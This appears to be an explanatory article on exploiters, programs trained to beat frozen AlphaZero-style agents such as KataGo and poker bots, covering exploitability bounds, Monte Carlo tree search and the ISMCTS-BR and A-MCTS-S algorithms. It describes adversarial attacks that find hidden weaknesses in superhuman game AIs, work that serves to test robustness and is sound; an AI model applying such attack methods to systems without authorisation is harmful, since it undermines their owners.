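# Search-based approximate best responses against AlphaZero-style game agents

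## Frozen game agents, tree search and best responses

A search-based approximate best response, or *exploiter*, is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent, the *victim*. The victim is also a trained agent, but its weights and settings stay frozen. Before each move, the exploiter searches possible continuations of the game, using a model of the victim to generate the victim's replies. The purpose is to test the victim, since an agent can beat every human and every rival program and still have a weakness that ordinary matches never reveal.

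Two groups did most of the early work. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind trained exploiters against agents for poker, chess, Go and several smaller games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a similar method against the Go program KataGo. Both groups relied on a few ideas from game theory and on one kind of tree search.

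### Policies, values and best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so it is a *two-player zero-sum game*. A *policy* gives a probability for each legal move in every situation a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy for it is three probabilities.

Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins against it half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the *best response*, meaning a policy that earns the highest expected result against one fixed opponent. A best response can do badly against other opponents. For example, always playing paper loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

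A player who chooses each move a third of the time has no such weakness, since every opposing policy averages exactly 0 against it. That 0 is the *value* of the game, the expected result that perfect play guarantees. Write $u_1(x, y)$ for player 1's expected result when player 1 uses policy $x$ and player 2 uses policy $y$. The value for player 1 is then

$$v_1 = \max_x \min_y u_1(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u_1(x, y).$$

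In the first expression, player 1 commits to the policy with the best worst case, and player 2 then responds with whatever hurts player 1 most. In a zero-sum game, who commits first doesn't matter, and player 2's value is $-v_1$. Two policies that each secure their player's value form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

### Exploitability and NashConv

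How far is a given agent from perfect play? One answer is to measure what a best response would gain against it. Let $\pi$ stand for the agent's policies in both seats (first and second player), let $\pi_{-i}$ be the policy sitting opposite seat $i$, and let $b(\pi_{-i})$ be a best response to it. Timbers and colleagues start from the gain available to the player in seat $i$ who switches to a best response while the opponent stays put:

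$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

*NashConv* adds up these gains, and *exploitability* divides the sum by the number of players:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi) = \sum_i u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{2}.$$

The subtracted terms drop out of the sum because $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ add to zero in a zero-sum game. Against the rock-heavy victim, a best response earns 0.25 as either player, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. Both measures are zero for perfect play.

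Summing over the seats also removes the need to know the game's value, which is unknown for large games. Suppose moving first is worth 0.2 under perfect play, and a best response to some agent earns 0.5 when it moves first and 0.1 when it moves second. Measured against the game's value, the gain is 0.3 in each seat (0.5 − 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2). The average of 0.5 and 0.1 is also 0.3, and it can be computed without knowing the 0.2.

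### Where exact computation stops

In a small game, a computer can find a best response by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known. At each of the victim's turns, it averages the values of the victim's possible moves, weighted by their probabilities. At each of its own turns, it picks the move with the highest value. This takes one pass over the game, so the amount of computation depends on the game's size.

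The largest well-known case where this worked is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts $3.194 \times 10^{14}$ decision points in this game. A decision point groups the situations that a player can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Counting every combination of cards and bets separately gives $3.162 \times 10^{17}$ game states.

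In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) used a higher count of $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states and estimated that one pass of the simple method would still take ten years at three billion states a second. They reduced this to 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. Much of the speedup came from organising the calculation by public information, so that one lookup of the victim's probabilities covered up to 1,326 possible hands. They also compared hands by rank instead of pair by pair, merged hands that differed only in interchangeable suits, and split the game into 24,570 pieces that separate processors could solve independently.

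The results showed that a tournament can reveal little about exploitability. Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds per game (a milliblind is a thousandth of the larger forced opening bet). Another entrant, Hyperborean.IRO, lost to Rockhopper by about 3 milliblinds per game but was exploitable for only 135. For comparison, an agent that folds every hand loses 750.

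No such speed-up would bring Go within reach. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $1.74 \times 10^{172}$ by MathWorld's count. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which leaves about $10^{170}$, the figure Timbers and colleagues give for Go's decision points. At three billion a second, one pass through them would take around $10^{153}$ years. In practice it would take even longer, because at each of the victim's turns the computer would have to run the victim's neural network to learn its move probabilities.

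### AlphaZero-style agents

The victims in chess and Go descend from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The *value head* estimates the expected result as a number $v$ from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). An agent can play directly from the policy head without searching, and a strong network plays quite well this way.

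Training starts from random weights and uses no human games. The program plays against itself, running a search of 800 simulated lines before every move. Each position from these games becomes a training example with two targets: the final result $z$, and the share $q_a$ of the search that went to each move. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

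The first term pulls the value head towards the actual results. The second pulls the policy head towards the search's choices, which are usually better than the policy head's own. The last term, scaled by a constant $c$, penalizes large weights. A better network then makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, without losing any.

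The same method can be used for different games, but each one needs its own trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. More important for exploiters is a limit within a single game. The network learns from positions that arise in self-play, and a different opponent can use legal moves to steer the game into kinds of positions that rarely came up in training.

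*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an AlphaZero-style Go program designed to learn with far less computing power. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and KataGo use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulated line at a time. An agent's number of *visits* is the number of lines it simulates per move; some papers call visits simulations or playouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each visit into four phases.

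1. Select. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree, choosing at each position by the rule given below, until the line leaves the tree.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on the new position, or use the actual result if the game has ended there.
4. Back up. Carry the value back along the line, updating the visit count and average value of every move on the way.

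When the search has used all its visits, the agent chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one from the current position. In training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, to add variety, while in matches it plays the most visited move.

The selection rule goes by the name PUCT. In Wu's version, the search moves to the child position $c$ with the highest score

$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + k \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + N(c)}.$$

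Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all the positions searched at or below $c$. $P(c)$ is the *prior*, the policy head's probability for the move that leads to $c$. $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$, and $T$ is the total number of visits to all children of the current position. The constant $k$, which Wu sets to 1.1, controls the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves with a high average value, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

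Take a position with three legal moves and 16 visits so far, so that the square root is 4.

| Move | Visits $N$ | Average value $V$ | Prior $P$ | Exploration term | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.1 × 0.5 × 4 / 11 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.1 × 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.1 × 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.44 | 0.49 |

The search selects C, although C has the lowest average, because one visit is little evidence of its value. Suppose the line continues to a new position that the network values at −0.35. Backing up this value gives C two visits and an average of (0.05 − 0.35) / 2 = −0.15. C's score drops to about 0.15 and A's is now about 0.41, so the next line goes through A.

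A move with no visits has no average value yet, so KataGo gives it a provisional value slightly below that of the position it is played from. During training, KataGo also mixes random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter on the noise and three quarters on the policy head's output, so that the search sometimes finds good moves with almost no prior.

At the opponent's turns, ordinary MCTS applies the same rule as at the searching agent's turns, but from the other side, so it follows the moves that look worst for the searching agent. It assumes that the opponent picks its own best move, as judged by the searching agent's network. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same network. With a limited number of visits, the backed-up values are averages over good and bad replies, but the visits increasingly concentrate on the strongest ones.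 According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), this kind of search converges to the value of perfect play in zero-sum games and to the optimal policy in single-agent problems.

### Freezing one player

The single-agent case matters most for an exploiter. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and reward, and its standard methods assume that the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. An opponent who is also learning violates that assumption. If the rock-heavy player notices that paper keeps winning and switches to scissors, what the other player has learned is out of date.

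Freezing the victim removes the problem. Against the rock-heavy player, rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 0.25 and −0.25 on average, so anyone who tries each move often enough will settle on paper. Chess and Go work the same way but take many more steps. The exploiter moves, the frozen victim replies with fixed probabilities, and the exploiter faces a new position. To the exploiter, the victim's reply is a chance event, like a roll of the dice in backgammon. The only reward is the game's result, and, as Timbers and colleagues note, the optimal policy in this environment is a best response to the victim.

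The victim's search settings must stay fixed along with its weights. The same KataGo network follows one policy when it plays directly from its policy head and another when it searches with 4,096 visits per move, so an exploiter must treat these as different opponents. The victim's search can include some randomness as long as the probability of each move in a given position doesn't change.

Reinforcement learning samples games instead of passing over all $10^{170}$ decision points, and relies on a neural network to generalise from the positions it has seen to similar ones. It doesn't guarantee a best response, and training may stop well short of one, so the exploiter's result is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent defends perfectly, which the frozen victim may not do, so the exploiter's search instead uses a model of the victim to choose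 moves on the victim's turns.

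## What an exploiter's win rate says about exploitability

Suppose an exploiter wins 90% of its games against a frozen victim and loses the rest. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it averages 0.8. No policy can earn more than a best response, so 0.8 is a lower bound on what a best response would earn against that victim in the same seat. The true value may be higher, since a better exploiter might find a worse weakness or exploit this one more reliably.

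A high win rate shows that the victim can be exploited, but a low one doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained Go exploiters that won only about 20% or 40% of their games until a curriculum of progressively stronger victims raised the figure to about 90%, so the low figures reflected the exploiters' training rather than the victim's strength. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) reason the same way about an extreme case, where a supposed best response earns less than the agent's own policy would earn in its place. They take this as a sign that the search budget was too small, not that the agent is unexploitable.

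### What the bound depends on

The bound depends on four premises, each of which can fail: the victim is fixed, the exploiter plays legal moves, the test uses the same rules and visit count as the claim, and no policy earns more than a best response.

A weakness in one version of a victim may be missing from another, even if the two differ only slightly. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing too early, then trained an exploiter against the modified program. This exploiter won by setting up a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. The right move in a seki is to pass, which the new rule forbade. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to play and lost by 25.5. The exploiter regularly beat the modified program this way but lost to the original, so its wins can't be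 used to estimate how exploitable the original is.

The premise about legal moves rules out some experiments that look like attacks. Lan and colleagues (2022) found that KataGo with fewer than 50 visits plays badly after an attacker adds two carefully chosen moves to the board, even though KataGo with 800 visits estimates that the extra moves hardly affect its chances. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting input is unrealistic, because KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and here those moves imply that KataGo has just chosen a poor one. Besides, an attacker who can force moves on an opponent could make it resign. The experiment exposes errors in KataGo's judgement, but it gives no bound on exploitability, because no player could follow this strategy in a real game.

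An exploiter's win rate depends on the scoring rules, and people and programs score Go differently. Human players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, stones still on the board generally count. One of Wang and colleagues' exploiters won by getting KataGo to pass while the exploiter still had stones on the board that human players would have removed. Its win rate therefore gives a bound on exploitability only under computer rules. The test was still fair, because KataGo's training had used these rules at least as often as any other set. The win rate also depends on the number of visits. The same exploiter won all 160 games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo searched with eight visits per move.

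By definition, no policy earns more against a victim than a best response does, but this holds only among policies with the same information. An exploiter can have full access to the victim's network, because a best response already assumes full knowledge of the victim's policy. It must not see the victim's hidden cards in poker or know in advance how the victim's random choices will turn out. An exploiter with that information could earn more than any legitimate policy, and its win rate would then overstate the victim's exploitability.

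Luck can also push a measured win rate above the true one. Wang and colleagues report a 72% win rate over 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits per move, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the measured rate gives an average result of 0.44, while the lower end of the interval gives only about 0.15. Picking the best of several exploiters makes the problem worse. Holeček and Lisý take the maximum over ten runs as the tightest lower bound, which is correct for expected results. When the results are measured, the top run was probably also lucky, so its exploiter should play a new set of games before anyone relies on its score.

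### Adding up the two seats

To turn exploiters' results into a bound on NashConv, Timbers and colleagues put an approximate best response in place of the exact one in each seat. Write $\hat b(\pi_{-i})$ for the exploiter trained to play seat $i$ against the victim's policy $\pi_{-i}$. Then

$$\text{ApproximateNashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i u_i(\hat b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) \le \text{NashConv}(\pi).$$

An exploiter that wins 90% of its games in one seat has an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in that seat. If it wins 80% in the other seat, its average payoff there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. ApproximateNashConv is the sum of the two, 1.4 out of a possible 2, and the victim's exploitability is at least half that, 0.7.

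An exploiter can use one network for both seats or a separate network for each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses separate exploiters to test whether Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, is easier to beat from some positions than from others. It treats the results as lower bounds on exploitability.

A win rate determines the average result only when games can't end in a draw. In Wang and colleagues' Go tests, White received 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. Chess allows draws, so a chess win rate means little without the draw rate. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an exploiter that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest averages +0.1, while one that wins 10% and loses the rest averages −0.8.

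The game's value also complicates results from a single seat. Nobody knows which colour wins 19×19 Go under perfect play when White gets 6.5 extra points. There are no draws, so the value is +1 for one colour and −1 for the other. If the exploiter in the example won 90% of its games as Black and 80% as White, its gain over the game's value would be as follows:

| Exploiter's seat | Average result | Gain if Black wins under perfect play | Gain if White wins under perfect play |
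|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |
| White | 0.6 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The sum is the same in both cases, but the gain in each seat differs. If Black wins under perfect play, a 90% win rate as Black doesn't show that the victim made any mistake, because a perfect player would win every game as Black. A negative gain means the exploiter played imperfectly.

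### When one losing line is enough

In poker, exploitability separates bad agents from mediocre ones fairly well. The cards change from hand to hand, so a mistake hurts the victim only in the hands where it comes up. Chess and Go start from the same position every time and have no hidden information or randomness. If the victim is also deterministic, always giving the same reply in the same position, an exploiter that has won once can repeat its moves and win every game.

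In Go without draws, this leaves only two possible values for a deterministic victim's exploitability. A best response always earns +1 when it plays the colour that wins under perfect play. When it plays the other colour, it earns +1 if the victim throws away its winning position in at least one line of play, and −1 otherwise. NashConv is therefore either 0 or 2, and exploitability either 0 or 1. An agent that resigns on its first move has the same exploitability, 1, as a superhuman program with a single losing line that no opponent has ever found.

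Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weaknesses, because optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. If every existing Go program has weaknesses, then all the deterministic ones probably have an exploitability of 1, and calculating it exactly would not help anyone choose between them.

Some randomness in the victim's play makes exploitability only slightly less extreme. If a line requires 100 particular replies from the victim, and the victim makes each one 99% of the time, the exploiter reaches the end of the line in $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its games. An exploiter that has also learned how to continue after the more common deviations will win more often.

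### Training effort as a second measure

Timbers and colleagues address this difficulty by also looking at how much training an exploiter needs. Their example comes from Leduc poker, a six-card game in which each player holds one card and one shared card appears later. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

One victim always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other is a CFR+ policy with an exploitability of 1.01. CFR+ is an algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium over many passes through the game, and this policy comes from only seven. Although the two victims are almost equally exploitable, exploiters trained against them have different learning curves, which track the exploiter's result during training. This makes sense, because an exploiter can win the folding agent's forced bet in every hand just by staying in. To win as much from the CFR+ policy, it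 has to learn how that policy bets with each card and when to bet, call or fold in response.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) define this idea as *training-compute robustness*. It is high if training an exploiter that beats the victim takes a lot of computing, which they report as a share of the computing used to train the victim. A victim is *human robust* if nobody can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make. It has high *inference-compute robustness* if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play. The resigning agent fails all three criteria, whereas a program with one well-hidden losing line could meet at least the first.

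However, training effort is weaker evidence of robustness than a win rate is of exploitability. A win rate against a fixed victim sets a minimum for how exploitable that victim is, and later work can only raise it. The effort spent training an exploiter sets only a maximum for the effort needed, because a better search, better starting weights or a better curriculum might find an exploit with much less. Heavy training therefore doesn't prove that a victim is hard to exploit, although an exploit found with little training does prove that it is easy. Comparisons between victims are most informative when the same training method produces both exploiters.

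The measured effort of training an exploiter also depends on the unit. Wang and colleagues estimate that their strongest exploiter took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it played fewer than 2% as many training games. Its training effort relative to KataGo's therefore looks about seven times smaller when measured in games than in compute. Each game took a lot of compute to generate late in training, when the victim searched up to 131,072 visits per move.

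### Exploiting a victim or outplaying it

An exploiter's win rate can give a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability even if the victim has no unusual weakness. For example, a copy of KataGo that is trained for longer or searches more will beat the original most of the time. Those wins set a lower bound because they show that the original falls short of perfect play, but they only confirm that a stronger player beats a weaker one, as an ordinary match would.

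Wang and colleagues therefore compare the exploiter's training and playing budgets with the victim's. Their exploiter trained with about a seventh of KataGo's compute and searched 600 visits per move. Its network had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40 and used about 1/48 as much compute per evaluation. An exploiter with so few resources is unlikely to have become the better Go player.

A more efficient training method could in principle produce a stronger program than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look for *non-transitivity*, a cycle like rock-paper-scissors in which the exploiter beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the exploiter. If the exploiter won by being better at Go in general, it should beat the baseline player too.

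As a human baseline, one author, a Go novice, played the strongest exploiter and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. A public bot running the same exploiter also played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Yet the exploiter beats KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles should become less common in games such as Go as the players get stronger, so the result was not obvious.

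Wang and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison: when the exploiter played humans, its search still predicted their moves using KataGo without search. They suspect that a better model of the human players would not have helped much, because their exploiters often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. The cycle exists either way, since the same program beats KataGo and loses to the novice. It is less certain how weak the exploiter would be with an accurate model of its human opponent.

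An exploiter can also fail this test while still relying on a specific weakness. If it starts from the weights of a strong Go program, it may keep most of that program's general skill while learning the exploit. An amateur would then lose to it, and so might every other player that the victim beats, leaving no cycle to find. The evidence would then have to come from the games themselves, for instance from a blunder that the victim makes repeatedly against this exploiter but rarely against equally strong opponents.

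## How the exploiter searches and learns

An exploiter has the same parts as an ordinary AlphaZero-style agent but differs in how it searches and trains. During search, it takes the victim's moves from a model of the victim. During training, it plays every game against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns.

### A tree with two moves

Suppose the exploiter must choose between two moves. Move A draws (0) whatever the victim replies. Move B wins (+1) if the victim makes a mistake and loses (−1) if it finds the right reply. The victim model assigns the mistake a 90% probability.

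An ordinary search expects the victim's best reply, so with enough visits it values B at −1 and plays A. A search that uses the victim model weights each reply by its probability instead:

$$V(B) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

This search plays B even though it will lose one game in ten. An ordinary agent is right to avoid B because it would lose every time against a perfect opponent, but avoiding B against this victim lowers the average score by 0.8 per game.

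If the victim makes the mistake with probability $p$, B is worth $2p - 1$, so B is the better move whenever $p$ is above one half. The model can therefore be quite inaccurate without changing the choice. An estimate of 60% would also lead the exploiter to play B. An error is more serious when the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of one half. If the model predicts 90% but the real victim makes the mistake only 30% of the time, the exploiter plays B and averages −0.4, when it could have had a draw.

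Exploiters seem to play this way in real games of Go. An experienced Go player who had watched KataGo's exploiter described its habits in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the attack. They said the exploiter spends a long part of the game in a position that loses against correct play. It leaves open replies that would ruin its plan, as long as KataGo is unlikely to choose them. Even after reaching a winning position, it often throws the win away several times, and KataGo fails to take advantage. Human players who copy the strategy are more careful and close off the opponent's chances once they are ahead.

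These are one commenter's impressions, but they match the arithmetic of the two-move tree. A refutation that the victim almost never plays barely lowers the value of the move that allows it, so the exploiter's search does little to avoid that move. The commenter also notes that this can fail against another program with the same weakness, which may happen to play the refutation.

### One line of the search

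Timbers and colleagues call their algorithm ISMCTS-BR, short for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". It extends local best response, an earlier method for poker that looks only a short way ahead. Before each move, the exploiter runs the search below, where $s$ is everything the exploiter can see and $h$ is the full state of the game, including any hidden cards.

```
start with an empty tree
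repeat n times:
    choose a full state h that fits s, given the victim's policy
    while h is not the end of the game and h is in the tree:
        if it is the exploiter's turn:
            pick the move with the highest PUCT score
        otherwise:
            sample a move from the victim model
        h = the state after that move
    if h is the end of the game:
        r = the actual result
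    otherwise:
        add h to the tree
        r = the exploiter's value head's estimate for h
    back up r along the line
return a move chosen by visit counts, and each move's share of the visits
```

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so the first step inside the loop is unnecessary. The rest is ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a different rule at the victim's turns.

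A line must stop as soon as it reaches the end of the game or a position outside the tree. The loop printed in the conference version of the paper wrongly continues while the game is unfinished *or* the position is not in the tree. Taken literally, that loop would play every line to the end of the game and never use the value head.

At the victim's turns, the search samples each reply about as often as the model predicts the victim will play it. If 100 lines go through move B, about 90 reach the win and 10 the loss, so B's average value settles near 0.8.

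Sampling also keeps the search narrow. A Go position can have more than 300 legal replies, but if the victim model puts 95% of its probability on three of them, nearly all the lines go through those three, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand will come up less than once, on average, in 600 visits.

The drawback is some random error. The first line through B has a 10% chance of ending in the loss, which would give B an average of −1. Suppose that A and B both have a prior of 0.5, that the exploration constant is 1.1, and that only lines reaching the end of the game count as visits. After that loss, the search turns to A, whose average is 0, while B's exploration term slowly grows with the total number of visits. The search returns to B only after A has had 16 visits, when B's score overtakes A's. A search with hundreds of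 visits recovers from the unlucky start, but one with ten visits would play A.

This may partly explain why the number of simulated lines had such a large effect on the results when Timbers and colleagues tuned their method on games with hidden information. They settled on 800 per move. The only other settings with a significant effect were the number of parallel search threads and the temporary penalty that steers threads onto different lines. Changing the network's architecture, the exploration constant or the training optimiser made little difference.

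The search needs the victim's move probabilities in positions that may never have arisen in a real game. Tseng and colleagues call the required access *gray-box*, meaning that the attacker can run the victim's policy network on any input but can't read its weights or compute gradients through it. Anyone who can run a copy of an open-source Go program has at least this much access. The policy head's probabilities may still differ from the victim's real play. In the AlphaZero experiments, for example, Timbers and colleagues sampled replies from the victim's policy head even when the victim itself searched before every move.

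### The formulas of A-MCTS-S

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built the same idea into KataGo's search and called it *adversarial MCTS* in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an earlier version of their KataGo paper. The basic variant, A-MCTS-S (the last S stands for "sample"), samples from the victim's policy head at the victim's turns. At the exploiter's turns it uses PUCT, but counts positions differently.

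Each position $x$ in the tree has a weight:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the exploiter is to move at } x, \\ 1 & \text{if the game has ended at } x, \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game has not ended.} \end{cases}$$

Let $D(x)$ be the set of positions in the tree at or below $x$, and let $\hat V(y)$ be the value head's estimate for position $y$, or the actual result if the game has ended there. The search uses a weighted count $S$ and a weighted average $\bar V$:

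$$S(x) = \sum_{y \in D(x)} w(y), \qquad \bar V(x) = \frac{1}{S(x)} \sum_{y \in D(x)} w(y)\, \hat V(y).$$

At the exploiter's turn in position $x$, the line continues to the child $c$ with the highest score

$$\bar V(c) + k \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the prior from the exploiter's own policy head and $k$ is the exploration constant. Subtracting 1 leaves $x$ itself out of the count. Apart from the weights, this is the usual PUCT formula.

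After the last visit, the exploiter picks each move $c$ with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited move. If two moves have counts of 80 and 20, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the counts are squared and the probabilities become about 94% and 6%.

For example, suppose the tree contains two positions, one just after move B, where the victim is to move, and one after the victim's reply, where the exploiter is to move. The value head estimates −0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A plain average would value B at 0.15, but the weighted average ignores the first estimate and gives 0.8.

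Wang and colleagues don't explain why their weights leave out the victim's positions, but their training method suggests a reason. The exploiter's network learns only from positions where the exploiter is to move. Its estimates for positions where the victim is to move are therefore extrapolations to a kind of input absent from its training, and averaging them in would add error to the values. Finished games count regardless of who would have moved next, because their results are known. Little is lost by ignoring the other victim positions, because later lines of search pass through them to the exploiter's next turn, a kind of position the value head was trained on. The pseudocode of ISMCTS-BR has no such weights and backs up the value head's estimate for every new position.

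Wang and colleagues also switched off the random noise that KataGo normally adds to the priors at the root of the tree. The search otherwise keeps KataGo's optimizations, such as storing each network evaluation so that a later line through the same position can reuse it.

Predicting the victim's moves takes most of the computation in this search. One evaluation of KataGo's network requires about 48 times as much computation as one of the exploiter's, so if half of the new positions in a search are victim turns, the victim's network accounts for about 98% of the operations. Shrinking the exploiter's network would therefore reduce the total very little, while a more elaborate victim model, such as one that runs its own search at every victim turn, quickly requires much more computation.

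### Guessing hidden cards

In poker, the victim's move probabilities depend on cards that the exploiter can't see, so the exploiter can't query them directly. Instead, it starts each simulated line by dealing the victim a possible hand. The victim keeps this hand for the rest of the line, so all its replies are based on the same cards.

The difficulty is deciding how often to deal each hand. Suppose the victim is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats the exploiter's, or a weak hand, which loses to it. The victim always bets with the strong hand and bets a quarter of the time with the weak one. The victim has just bet, and the exploiter can fold and lose 1 chip, or call and win or lose 2.

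| Victim's hand | Probability of the deal | Probability of betting with it | Product | Probability after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2 |

Calling earns $0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 2 = -1.2$ on average, which is worse than folding for −1. A search that kept dealing both hands equally often would value a call at 0 and call every time. More visits wouldn't help, because with the wrong mix of hands the estimate would still converge to 0.

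The last column is the *posterior* distribution, the probabilities of the hands after taking the victim's actions into account. For a full state $h$ that fits what the exploiter has seen, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{p_c(h)\, \rho(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} p_c(h')\, \rho(h')}.$$

Here $p_c(h)$ is the probability of the deal, and $\rho(h)$ is the product of the victim's probabilities for the actions it has taken so far. The exploiter's own action probabilities cancel because it must act the same way in states it can't tell apart.

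The posterior depends on this victim's policy. If the victim bet half the time with a weak hand, the probability of a strong hand after a bet would fall to two thirds. Calling would then lose 0.67 on average, which is better than folding. The exploiter should call whenever the victim bets more than a third of its weak hands, and it needs the victim's actual policy to determine whether this is the case.

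Earlier versions of information set search did not sample from this posterior. Timbers and colleagues say that those versions work against basic agents but don't converge to an exact best response. ISMCTS-BR samples each hand with its correct probability, and the victim's later replies follow its policy for that hand, so the average result of a move approaches its true expected result against the victim. As far as Timbers and colleagues know, their algorithm was the first to combine exact posterior sampling with this kind of search and a PUCT-style selection rule.

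Besides sampling the victim's hands correctly, the search must avoid choosing the exploiter's actions based on the sampled hand. If the tree kept separate statistics for each of the victim's hands, the exploiter would learn to fold against the strong hand and call against the weak one. The search would then value the position at $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$, which no player could achieve without seeing the victim's cards. ISMCTS-BR prevents this by indexing the exploiter's statistics only by what the exploiter can see. Simulations with strong and weak hands then update the same entry, so the search has to find one action that works best across the mix of hands.

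Exact sampling limits the method to games with a manageable number of hidden states, because the program has to list every state that fits the exploiter's observations and keep a probability for each. This is practical in Texas hold'em, where the victim can hold at most 1,225 different hands once the exploiter has seen its own two cards. After each of the victim's actions, the program looks up the probability of that action with every hand and updates the list. In a card game where each player holds 13 cards from a single deck, the list would have about 8.1 billion entries, and a neural-network victim would need a separate evaluation for each.

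Timbers and colleagues therefore restrict their method to games in which this list, the *belief space*, fits in memory. The size of the game matters much less. The list never needs more than 1,225 entries in no-limit hold'em, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and it needs only one entry in Go, which has even more decision points.

In games with hidden information, an inaccurate victim model predicts the wrong replies, as it would in Go, and also skews the posterior over the victim's hand. The search then plans for hands that the victim is unlikely to hold.

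### Training against the victim

The search depends on the exploiter's two heads, which learn from complete games against the real victim. The exploiter searches before each of its moves, while the victim plays with its own frozen settings. At the end of the game, the program stores one training example per exploiter turn, with the same two targets as in AlphaZero: the search's visit shares $q_a$ and the final result $z$. Wang and colleagues named this procedure *victim-play*, and Tseng and colleagues later used it against KataGo networks with defences against the first attacks.

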